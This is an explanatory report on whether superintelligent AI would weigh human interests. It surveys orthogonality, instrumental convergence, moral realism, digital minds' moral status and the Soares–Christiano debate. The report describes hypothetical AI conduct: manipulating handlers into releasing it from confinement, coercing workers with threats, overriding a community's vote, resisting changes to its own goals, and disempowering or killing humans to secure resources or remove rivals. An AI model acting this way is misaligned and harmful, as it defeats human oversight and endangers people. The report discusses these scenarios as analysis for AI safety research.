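# Would Humans Matter to Superintelligences? Human Interests, Manipulation and Bypassing

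## What it would mean for humans to matter to a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task, including strategy and social skill. If people build such systems, the future of humans may depend on whether what is good or bad for humans changes what the systems do. This question is harder to answer if there are several systems that deal mainly with one another, since humans would then be a third party to most of what happens. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on the question for more than twenty years. Nobody has a superintelligence to experiment on, so they have mostly argued from general claims about intelligence, goals and power.

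The definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which requires great superiority in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Social skills matter here because a system that outdid people at chemistry but not at persuasion would pose a different and probably smaller problem. Bostrom excluded the chess computer Deep Blue because it was good at only one thing. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community, which can do things no individual could but are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, requiring a system to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence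 might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

In November 2026, a public dispute broke out over whether superintelligence already exists. A mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had used the company's model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. After the proof was announced, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, took a middle position, saying that superintelligence "is arriving" but that gaps remain in specialist know-how and experimentation. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported that mathematicians were still checking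 the proof. Even a correct proof would do little to show that Claude meets Bostrom's definition, which covers far more than one field. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* still called superintelligence hypothetical and noted that nobody has agreed on a technical threshold for it. Some technology leaders also use the word as a new name for AI in general, and Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* objected to this. The arguments below concern superintelligence in the older, stricter sense.

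### Goals, means and rivals

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from what its makers, or humanity at large, would want. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Designers may state the objective badly, so that the system pursues what they asked for instead of what they wanted. Or training may reward the right behaviour without anyone knowing why the system produces it, since many goals would lead to the same behaviour in training but to different behaviour afterwards.

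According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the example of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so the thesis leaves open whether such an AI would be wise or fully rational. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), made a similar point by noting that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17. The thesis concerns what is possible and gives no probability that engineers will produce an AI that counts sand. Bostrom also allowed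 exceptions to what is possible, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal.

Instrumental convergence is the companion claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent that no longer exists, or no longer has its goal, is unlikely to achieve that goal, and an agent with mature technology could use matter and energy for almost any project. A system that cares only about the digits of pi could calculate more of them with the matter and energy people live on, though it has no hostility toward anyone. Bostrom added in a footnote that human beings might be threats to such a system and are certainly physical resources.

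Bostrom worked most of this out for a singleton, an agent without serious rivals that can set policy for the whole world. A multipolar world has several comparably powerful AI systems, none of which controls the rest. He conceded that rivals complicate the argument in ways nobody yet understands well. For instance, if competitors already hold the accessible resources, a latecomer may have nothing left to acquire. An agent with rivals must also consider how they will react to its actions, including how it treats people.

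### Knowing about people and giving them weight

Russell argues that a machine may well be aware that its plan causes trouble for humans, but if its objective leaves that trouble out, the trouble is "none of its concern". He was answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had objected, roughly, that a system clever enough to outwit humanity would be clever enough to notice the harm it was doing.

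In *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, on the site for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish understanding a moral precept from being moved by it. Their example is ChatGPT, which seems to understand that psychotic people should take their medication and sleep regularly, but has encouraged some of them in their delusions. The example is weaker than the principle, because such cases are hard for a chatbot to identify and ChatGPT may not have recognised the situation. A rat-catcher is a clearer example, since he knows more about the habits of rats than most people who keep them as pets, and uses that knowledge to kill them.

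A superintelligence could model people in great detail and still ignore their interests. Whether humans matter to it depends on the weight it gives those interests, which is how much its choices change in response to what is good or bad for humans. One could test this by keeping everything else about a decision fixed, making one option worse for people, and seeing whether the agent chooses differently. If a planner would put a dam in the same place whether it flooded ten homes or ten thousand, the homes have no weight in the decision, even if the planner has surveyed them accurately. Detailed knowledge can make matters worse, because an agent that knows what frightens people is better able to steer them.

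Weight can come from different places:

- *Intrinsic weight* is weight given to humans for their own sake. A man pays the vet's bills for an old dog that no longer guards anything.
- *Instrumental weight* depends on what humans can supply, do or prevent. A dairy farmer keeps his cows healthy because sick cows give less milk.
- *Indirect weight* exists because a third party, a law or a norm protects humans. A builder leaves the bats in a roof alone because the law forbids him to disturb them.

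The builder may obey the law out of prudence, just as the farmer cares for his cows out of prudence. The two cases are still worth distinguishing because they fail under different conditions. The farmer's care ends when he gives up dairying, whereas the builder's restraint ends when the law lapses or the inspectors stop coming, neither of which the bats can prevent. Bostrom warned against relying on instrumental reasons for safety. In his example, an agent that cooperates because cooperation yields more digits of pi would change its conduct at once if destroying the human species would yield more. The same warning applies to legal protection that an agent respects only because it fears the penalty.

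Intrinsic weight survives those changes, but an AI that gives humans intrinsic weight might still alter them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to preserve humanity but preserves a version it has edited to suit its taste.

### A rule for when an agent spares people

A small inequality helps to keep these quantities apart. It is this report's own explanatory device, its numbers are invented, and no work named here contains it. An agent spares human interests when

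w·h + r > c

Here h is the loss humans would suffer, and w is the intrinsic weight the agent gives to each unit of that loss. r is what the agent gains by leaving humans alone, through trade, avoided retaliation and the reactions of others, so it includes both instrumental and indirect weight. c is what the agent gives up by leaving them alone, such as the value of the land they occupy. Everything is in the agent's own units of value.

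Suppose h = 100, w = 0.001 and c = 1. The agent's regard for humans contributes 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If r = 0.5, the left side is 0.6, which is less than 1, so the agent displaces the humans. If r = 1, the left side is 1.1, so the agent spares them, but nearly all of the protection comes from r. For regard alone to protect the humans, with r at zero, w would have to exceed c/h = 0.01, ten times the assumed value.

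By the same arithmetic, a tiny w is enough when the agent would give up very little by sparing people. With w = 0.001 and r = 0, the agent still spares them as long as c is below 0.1. Much of the disagreement about whether slight regard would save anyone is therefore about c, the amount a superintelligence would give up by leaving people where they are.

The return can also be negative. If people whom the agent leaves alone might attack it or switch it off, leaving them alone endangers the agent, in addition to what it gives up by doing so. At r = −0.5, the agent would hold back only if w exceeded 0.015. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma of this sort, in which humans and an AI each fear the other's next move and may have reason to strike first, though both would prefer to cooperate.

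The rule simplifies a good deal. It gives the agent two options when there may be many, and it treats h as a single number that the agent measures as people would. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the agent would measure it that way. The rule also covers only whether the agent spares humans. A hen on an egg farm is spared because of r alone, and that tells us little about how well she lives.

### Used, manipulated, bypassed

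People can fare badly under an agent with a low w even if it never tries to destroy them. An agent *uses people as instruments* when it treats them as means to its own ends, whether for their labour, their position or the effect their fate has on someone else. It *manipulates* them when it influences them by evading or exploiting their judgement rather than informing it, though philosophers dispute the exact boundary. It *bypasses* them when it settles outcomes that matter to them and their decisions make no difference, whether or not it deceives them. Any of these can happen without the others.

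An AI system might need technicians to keep a power station running, and truthfully tell them that it will cut off their town's water if they stop working. They understand the threat, so the system has not bypassed their judgement. Their decision also still has a large effect, since the station would stop if they all walked out, but the system is openly using them by force.

Manipulation without use is an odder case, because manipulators usually want something from the person they manipulate. But a health assistant devoted to its user's welfare might exaggerate a scan result to scare him out of smoking. The assistant wants no service from him, and whether he stops smoking still depends on his choice, but it has tricked him into making that choice.

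Suppose that two AI systems running neighbouring power grids agree to flood a valley for a reservoir. They publish accurate plans. The residents vote unanimously against the scheme, but the systems flood the valley on the planned date anyway. The residents' decision makes no difference to the outcome. Neither system misleads them or needs them for anything.

Real cases would often be mixed. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer, with only a text channel to the outside, might persuade its handlers to release it. If it did so by exploiting their weaknesses, it would be both using and manipulating them, and everyone else would have no say in the release. Russell's present-day example is the social-media algorithm that learns to get more clicks by changing users' preferences, though in that article he asserts the effect in one sentence, without measurements.

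The sparing rule gives some idea of how an agent will treat people. If r is high because people are useful, the agent has reason to keep and use them. If r and w are both close to zero, it has little reason to pay attention to them. Manipulating people's decisions makes sense only while those decisions still affect something the agent wants.

### What ants and gorillas are meant to show

The flooded valley example is adapted from one by the physicist Stephen Hawking, with people in place of ants. In a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, Hawking said that the media had misrepresented his view of AI (CNNMoney, 2015). He thought the danger lay in AI's competence and did not require malice. In his example, someone in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants but floods an anthill because it is in the area to be flooded. In the terms of the rule, this happens because w and r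 are about zero and moving the dam costs something.

Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a notice for Bostrom's book of that name, observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would come to depend in the same way on a superintelligence. This could be true even if the superintelligence cared about humans. Many people value gorillas for their own sake, and laws protect gorillas from many of the people who don't, but gorillas can do little to ensure that this continues.

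Both comparisons break down because neither ants nor gorillas built human beings, and ants cannot talk to us. In Campanella's (2024) retelling of what AI researchers call the gorilla problem, the gorillas' ancestors gave rise to the human line by pure chance. People, by contrast, would build the first superintelligence, or at least the systems that build it, and so would have a chance to influence w before it had any power over them. The Oxford Martin School notice calls this the advantage of the first move. This advantage does not guarantee that a superintelligence would value human welfare. Bostrom thought in 2012 that a machine valuing nothing but the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that did. Still, people can plan for superintelligence in a way that ants could not plan for humans. Hawking's answer, which the Future of Life Institute reprinted, ended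 by asking a teacher to make his students think about how to ensure AI's beneficial use.

The ability to talk bears more on r. People can make offers, give warnings and agree to get out of the way, and Grace (2023) argues that the lack of such communication is the main reason humans do not trade with ants. Both pictures also contain a single dominant species, so the engineer at the dam does not have to consider how a rival power that cares about ants would respond. A superintelligence in a multipolar world might have to consider how a rival that cares about humans would respond.

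## Whether superintelligences would reach moral views that protect humans

A superintelligence might care about humans because its makers managed to build it that way. Some philosophers have suggested that it could happen without the makers' help. On this view, a mind that was intelligent enough would work out what is right and then do it, so that even a system built to count sand would come to treat people decently. Every superintelligence would then have a high w, the weight it gives to human losses, and people would have less to fear from a world with many of them. The argument has four premises:

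1. Some moral truths, or some requirements of reason, hold for every agent, whatever it happens to want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. An agent that discovered them would want to comply, strongly enough to outweigh its other goals.
4. Complying would mean protecting humans.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If, for illustration, each premise has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). This is not the chance that humans do well, because an AI could protect them for another reason, such as care it acquired in training.

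### Moral truth and the ability to find it

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes or wants. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study what moral claims are and whether they can be true, accepted realism or leaned towards it. About 26% rejected it or leaned against it.

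*Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths with mathematical ones and concludes that, if moral truths are real in the same sense, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI systems would agree on them. Two civilisations that had never met would both find that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and perhaps they would both find that cruelty is wrong. But mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, while philosophers have no agreed way to settle questions such as whether it is wrong to eat fish, so moral truths might exist and still be very hard for any mind to identify.

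Ethics is at least partly a matter of reasoning, and Bostrom accepted in 2003 that a superintelligence would do that part better than people. He suggested that people unsure how to judge an outcome could ask the superintelligence what they themselves would conclude if they had a very long time to think.

Dung reports some historical evidence from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany, though the physicist Werner Heisenberg is a striking exception. This is weak evidence about machines. Some of those scientists, such as Einstein, were Jews whom the regime persecuted, so they did not need exceptional intelligence to oppose it. All of them were also human, and most presumably began with an ordinary capacity for sympathy and shame. Intelligence may go with decency in people who have that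 capacity but not in a mind that starts without it.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to evidence depend on each other. He bases this hypothesis partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, engineers who removed moral sensitivity from a highly intelligent system might damage the rest of its intelligence. As Dung notes, the hypothesis would make moral ability the default, but Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

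Current chatbots partly fit this picture. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), recent versions handle difficult moral dilemmas well. They seem to have reached the highest stages on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from fear of punishment to impartial principle. Because these systems learned from vast amounts of human moral writing, their performance is weak evidence of what a machine would discover on its own. The same paper concludes that chatbots have no equivalent of biological drives, values or feelings. If that is right, a system can give good moral advice without caring whether anyone, including itself, follows it.

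### From knowing to caring

David Hume thought that beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire. On this view, new information changes what a person does by showing her how to get what she already wants, as when she learns that the shop is shut and turns back. Immanuel Kant thought that reason makes demands of its own. He held that a fully rational agent acts only on principles that it could will every rational agent to follow. Such an agent would not make a promise it intended to break, because making an exception for itself would be bad reasoning.

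The philosopher Tim Mulgan observes in an essay for Oxford University Press, *What might superintelligences value?*, that Hume's view prevails in popular debate about superintelligence. He finds that view reasonable for many possible machines. A short-sighted machine might be very efficient at getting what it wants without having anything like conscious values. But he thinks Kant becomes relevant once people try to build machines that are reliably friendly. Such a machine would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals that others can thwart, or relationships that can go badly. It would therefore have to be a rational agent, and if Kant was right, the values of rational agents converge.

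Mulgan sketches one way this could happen. Any agent has reason to want knowledge, since knowledge helps with almost every goal. Superintelligences trying to understand the universe completely might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of value, and the discovery might change the desires of any rational agent that made it. He says we cannot rule this out until we understand the universe ourselves. A Humean would reply that the agent wanted the knowledge to serve its existing goals, and might keep using it for them after learning that the universe had a purpose.

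David Chalmers discussed the same question in 2010. If more intelligent machines are more rational, and more rational machines are more moral, then machines that design ever more intelligent successors would also design ever more moral ones. Chalmers thought this would be a problem for anyone hoping to fix an AI's values in advance, because a later system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational. He leaned towards Hume's view that rationality doesn't determine values, though he was not certain. He noted that people who write about AI tend to assume that goals are separate from reasoning, but that this isn't obviously true of every AI, or of humans. However, Kant, who tied morality to rationality, may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, and a machine could be extremely intelligent without it.

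Bostrom uses a similar distinction to show that the orthogonality thesis (that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal) does not depend on Hume's theory of motivation. Even if moral beliefs motivate every agent that holds them, the thesis could still be true, because an agent might have other desires that override those beliefs, or might become superintelligent without ever forming them. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man might still be very skilled at planning his appointments around it. Bostrom is concerned with that sort of skill because it would let a superintelligence achieve its goals.

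*Moral internalism*, a more recent attempt to connect knowing with caring, holds in its strong form that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If there are moral truths, as moral realists hold, and a superintelligence would know them, internalism seems to imply that it would be motivated to follow them. Dung credits this argument to Olle Häggström, who, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), calls the metaethical views it needs highly contested. In the survey that Dung cites, about 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% rejected or leaned against it. If views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is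 probably lower.

Dung argues that the inference fails even if strong internalism is true. He considers amoralists, who understand morality very well but do not care about it, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on moral philosophy and feels no inclination to act on them. Strong internalists accept that such a professor could exist, but say she isn't making genuine moral judgements when she uses words like "ought". They would likewise say that a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this would not make humans any safer. Many internalists hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate agents who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

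This reply does not refute Kant's position, because Kant held that the professor makes an error of reasoning, and such an error might show up in the rest of her thinking. Dung says that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent cannot have or learn certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular goals. He thinks current methods are evidence against this. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a system by rewarding it, and they can make it good at collecting almost any reward they specify. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because doing so scores points. But these are narrow skills, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real-world tasks from just any reward.

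### Whether it would revise its goals

People sometimes change what they fundamentally care about, and the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence should be able to reconsider its goals too. Dung agrees that it could, but doubts that it would want to. An agent judges a change of goals by its current goals, and a system that wants paperclips can foresee that becoming moral would mean fewer paperclips. The same reasoning protects good goals. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a friend who really cares about you does not try to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you.

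An agent sometimes has reason to change its final goals. Bostrom mentions one that adopts keeping its promises as a final goal, and lets others verify this, so that they will trust it enough to make deals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) claims to have counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis, on which almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. The counterexamples do not refute the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment. In Bostrom's example, the agent changes its goal because the change serves its old goals. Such changes would benefit humans only if those the agent wanted to please cared how it treated humans.

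The best-known case against expecting morality to emerge by itself is Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman's *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010). Fox and Shulman consider three ways greater intelligence might improve an agent's behaviour. The agent might treat people well because doing so benefits it, develop lasting benevolent dispositions, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They find these ways either insufficient or unlikely to work unless designers deliberately prepare for them.

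According to *Benevolence* (2012), an encyclopedia entry edited by Fox and others, people often cooperate because they expect something in return or want a good reputation, but humans can reward and punish only agents of roughly equal power. Some people who first cooperate for advantage later come to value others' welfare for its own sake, a shift the entry attributes to Kant's account of morality. The entry describes this shift as unlikely in a powerful AI, which would have reason to keep its existing goals.

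In a talk on the subject, Fox used horses to illustrate the limits of benevolence based on usefulness. Lincoln Cannon (not the Cannon who writes with Müller) replied in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. This is a fair point, because some people treat animals better even though animals can't bargain for it. But other people confine hens to cages, so human intelligence has so far been compatible with both kinds of treatment.

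Cannon also questioned whether an agent with a simple goal could pursue it ruthlessly without defeating itself. An AI that wanted to win at chess or make money might destroy the conditions that chess and money depend on. That risk would restrain an AI whose goal requires people, but calculating pi doesn't require any. His better objection is that humans, and even ordinary programs, have several goals that compete and shift with circumstances, so a mind with one rigid goal may not be intelligent enough to count as a superintelligence. Bostrom's argument from friendship was explicitly about a superintelligence with a clearly identified top goal, and he admitted that humans may not have one. A superintelligence with vague or conflicting goals would have to decide what it wanted, and moral arguments might influence that decision. This seems to be the most promising argument for convergence, though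 the system's conclusions would still depend on the goals it started with. Cannon agreed with Fox that people should work to engineer benevolence rather than rely on it emerging.

### A moral superintelligence might rank humans low

Humans might not be safe even if superintelligences discover moral truths and act on them. Mulgan calls the optimistic view "illicitly anthropocentric", because the values on which superintelligences converge might have nothing to do with us. They might come to believe in a God to whom humans are irrelevant, and a machine designed to be friendly might reluctantly set humans aside for a higher purpose. In that case, trying to make superintelligences rational enough to be friendly could leave people worse off than not trying.

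Even a benevolent superintelligence might not favour humans. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, imagines a superintelligence that can take up the perspective of any being. He sees no reason why it would be friendly to humans in particular, and doubts that it would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to go on living as we do. Chalmers raised a similar worry about an AI that valued humans only as instances of conscious or intelligent life, since other things could be instances too. According to *Against Coercion*, an AI that is a genuine moral agent follows objective values whatever its designers want, and people would notice the difference wherever their own values were mistaken. Dung accepts that a moral superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and says that we probably ought not to resist it in that case.

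How far such an agent would protect humans depends partly on the *moral status* of humans. A being has moral status if it or its interests matter morally for the being's own sake. On a *threshold* account, every being with certain capacities, such as the ability to reason about what to do, has the same full status. A mind that reasons a thousand times better than a human therefore has no higher status. Kant's view fits this pattern, since he thought every rational being has a dignity that others must respect. On a *scalar* account, status rises with the capacities that confer it. If a dog has lower status than a human because its mental life is simpler, a superintelligence with a far richer mental life might have higher status than a human.

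Philosophers have debated this question in the context of human enhancement. In 2009 Allen Buchanan defended the threshold account. He doubted that enhancement could create a status higher than that of persons, or that people would lose their rights if it did. In the same year, Jeff McMahan took seriously the possibility of beings who stand above persons roughly as persons stand above animals, and who might have stronger protection against being sacrificed. Nicholas Agar argued in 2013 that such beings are possible and that it would be wrong to create them, because it might then be morally permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for their sake. Thomas Douglas, also writing in 2013, thought that both Buchanan's defence and the objection to enhancement failed. In his view, ordinary people might lose some of their immunity from permissible harm without the distribution of immunity across all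 beings becoming any worse.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider whether an AI could have superhuman moral status, which would make it what they call a *super-patient*. One might follow the philosopher Shelly Kagan and multiply the importance of each interest by the status of whoever has it. If a digital mind had ten times the status of a human, its headache would count as much as ten equally painful human headaches. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that super-patients are controversial, but they find it suspicious to suppose that human-sized minds would happen to be the best way of turning resources into awareness or moral status.

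One answer to this suspicion, on a threshold account, is that a being may either have or lack the ability to reason about what to do. On some other accounts, relationships can also raise a being's status. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, mention Mary Anne Warren's view that pets and babies gain status from their ties to beings of higher status. Humans might gain status from their ties to superintelligences in the same way, but that status would depend on the ties lasting.

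### A trillion minds with equal standing

Digital minds could have stronger moral claims than humans without having a higher moral status. Shulman and Bostrom use *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. The idea descends from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could come to resemble it, some of them fairly mundane. Digital minds may need far fewer resources than humans to stay alive. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster, fitting thousands of years of experience into a calendar year.

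They might also enjoy life more. Evolution may have made human pain more intense than human pleasure because a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing within moments, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. Engineers would not have to copy that imbalance. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, they could build minds whose only desire is already satisfied, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars.

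Digital minds could also be very numerous, since anyone with enough hardware can copy software. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse large populations with super-beneficiaries, which are individuals that get more out of resources than any human does. The objection is right about the definition, but a large population can outweigh humanity even if each member counts only as much as one human.

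Suppose there are 8 billion humans and a trillion digital minds, each with equal standing and an equal claim on resources. Humans then hold about 0.8% of the claims. Now suppose a superintelligence could turn the land and energy that humans use over to computers, and that doing so would cost each human 100 units of well-being and give each digital mind 1. Humans would lose 800 billion units and digital minds would gain a trillion, so an agent that simply adds up well-being would go ahead, as it would for any loss below 125 units per human.

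This agent counts human losses in full, so w = 1 in the sparing rule from the previous section, w·h + r > c. It still wouldn't spare humans, because h is 800 billion while c, what it gives up by sparing them, is a trillion. An agent that cared only about pi would count just the computing power in c, but an impartial moral agent also has to count everyone who would benefit from displacing humans.

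Other moral views give different results in the same case:

- *Rights.* If each human has a right not to be killed or dispossessed for the benefit of others, the totals do not settle the matter and the agent must leave the humans alone. However, Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could still have stronger claims to state aid and to natural resources. A right to keep what one has may protect a farm without giving the farmer any share of the asteroids.
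- *Priority to the worse off.* If humans are worse off than the digital minds, a unit of well-being may count for more when it goes to a human. In the example, any extra weight above 25% reverses the decision. But the digital minds might be the ones who are worse off. Shulman and Bostrom describe fully developed minds that their owners delete almost at once, because a newer version would earn more on the same hardware.
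- *A reserved share.* Humans could receive a fixed fraction of resources regardless of how many other minds exist. An equal share per head would give them 0.8% in the example, but only 0.0008% if the digital population grew to a quadrillion. A reserved share of 0.01% would be worth less than equal division at first, and more once there were over about 80 trillion digital minds.

Familiar institutions can have the same problem as adding up well-being. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income that pays every mind equally. As digital minds multiplied, the payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. Giving equal weight to equal benefits instead would send most of the money to digital minds, because the sum that buys a human one day of life might buy a digital mind a year. Democracy would not protect humans either, since a trillion digital voters could rewrite the property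 laws.

### Shulman and Bostrom's proposals

Shulman and Bostrom suggest reserving a small share of resources for humans as a compromise. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wanted only to maximise total well-being would find the last policy about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think ordinary people might find it at least 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. If total wealth grew ten-thousandfold, 0.01% of it would equal all of today's wealth. The 90% figure is a judgement, not a calculation, and it depends on people not much minding that they own so small a fraction of the world.

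A superintelligence that was unsure of its moral conclusions would have some reason to accept this compromise. Giving humans nothing would be a terrible mistake if they mattered more than it thought, whereas reserving 0.01% for them would leave nearly everything for its other goals.

The compromise would soon collapse if digital minds could multiply and vote without restriction. Shulman and Bostrom want any restriction to be one that people would accept for humans in the same situation. They imagine humans who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Society would probably limit reproduction by issuing permits or requiring parents to post a bond to cover the child's needs. If people could clone themselves at will, they might have to share one vote with their clones. The test is meant to prevent anyone from treating digital minds worse just because they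 run on silicon or came into existence in an unusual way. Bostrom and Shulman later added that people should prefer to create minds whose wishes do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population.

The arrangement would also have to last. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wars, revolutions and expropriations might keep happening at their historical rate, but measured in digital time. A society that ran a thousand times faster than ours would then go through a century's worth of upheaval in about five weeks, and a human who lived 80 years would live through about 800 such periods. They therefore think human security requires extremely stable peace and economic protections.

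To keep the arrangement stable, the 2020 paper suggests creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve it and would design their successors to want the same. Some philosophers object to parents engineering their children's preferences, and the objection might apply here too. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that a well-designed one might support human interests without inner conflict. In 2023 they conceded that even informed consent does not reliably protect an AI's interests if someone has engineered the consent.

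This plan is also hard to combine with the hope that superintelligences will discover moral truth. If the orthogonality thesis is right, minds that want to protect humans have good reason to keep wanting to, but if Kant was right, they might reason their way to different values, which might not include a reserved share for humans.

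## Whether AI would care about humans a little, and whether a little would be enough

Shulman and Bostrom would reserve 0.01% of resources for humans. Soares and Paul Christiano, who both work on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, have argued over whether an AI would devote even a trillionth of its resources to people, which is a hundred million times less. An AI could do this without having discovered any moral truth, if it had a slight preference, perhaps left over from training, that people get some of what they want. Whether that would save anyone depends partly on how many resources it would take, since a trillionth would be enough for some ways of sparing people but not others.

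### What an indifferent AI would do

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) argues that an AI that gives humans no weight could take the biosphere as well as the Sun, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. This answers a common hope that such an AI would ignore humans because the Sun and the asteroids hold far more energy and material than Earth's living things do. Soares recalled, without rechecking the sum, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. This is very little energy, but an agent with no regard for humans would have no reason to leave it.

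Most people in this scenario would die as a side effect. For example, if an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze. Soares also gives a reason for killing people deliberately. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival, and he thinks killing them is probably easier than defending everything against whatever they build next. In the sparing rule, w·h + r > c, this makes r negative. However, an AI that could enclose the Sun could presumably also stop people from running chip factories, so this reason applies mainly while the AI's control is incomplete.

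Soares considers the objection that humans have not killed all the cows. He replies that nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's atoms into something more useful than a cow. Horse numbers fell sharply after cars arrived, and he says the remaining horses are there because some people like having them around. So he accepts that an AI that liked having humans around would spare them. But he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

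### Christiano's case for slight kindness

Christiano disputed this in 2023, mostly in comments under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. The post argued that a broad concern for other beings is one more human value, which AIs will not automatically share. Without objecting to that claim, Christiano disputed the suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms.

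He measured an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping whatever weak agents exist get what they want. He thought it safe to say that humanity's share is well over a millionth. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a millionth is around $100 million, and people spend far more than that on animal shelters and nature reserves. Anyone confident that an AI's share would fall below a trillionth is therefore confident that it would be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only highly intelligent minds we have observed.

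Christiano also argued that such small amounts of kindness take almost no resources, so evolution and training exert little pressure to remove them. Whether a mind has them then depends on accidents of its development. A mind whose preferences are a jumble of loosely related drives is more likely to have at least one that concerns the welfare of others.

Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents that made humans kind, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and people's use of empathy to understand one another. On Christiano's reading, Yudkowsky concluded that aliens had perhaps a 5% chance of being kind, and AI systems close to none. Christiano thought the list supported the opposite conclusion, because if ten unrelated things each made humans somewhat kinder, other minds have probably had accidents of their own that made them kinder. AI systems, for example, learn from the writing of people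 who are often kind, and companies reward these systems for treating users well.

Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives when our ancestors were not clever enough to work out when kindness did not benefit them, whereas engineers keep training an AI as it becomes cleverer. If training often made kindness a serious disadvantage, the AI would eventually lose it. Christiano doubted that ordinary training does this, but agreed that it could.

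His evidence comes from a single species, humans, who spend much more on using animals against their interests than on protecting them. This does not refute Christiano, who was discussing only cases in which kindness requires almost no sacrifice.

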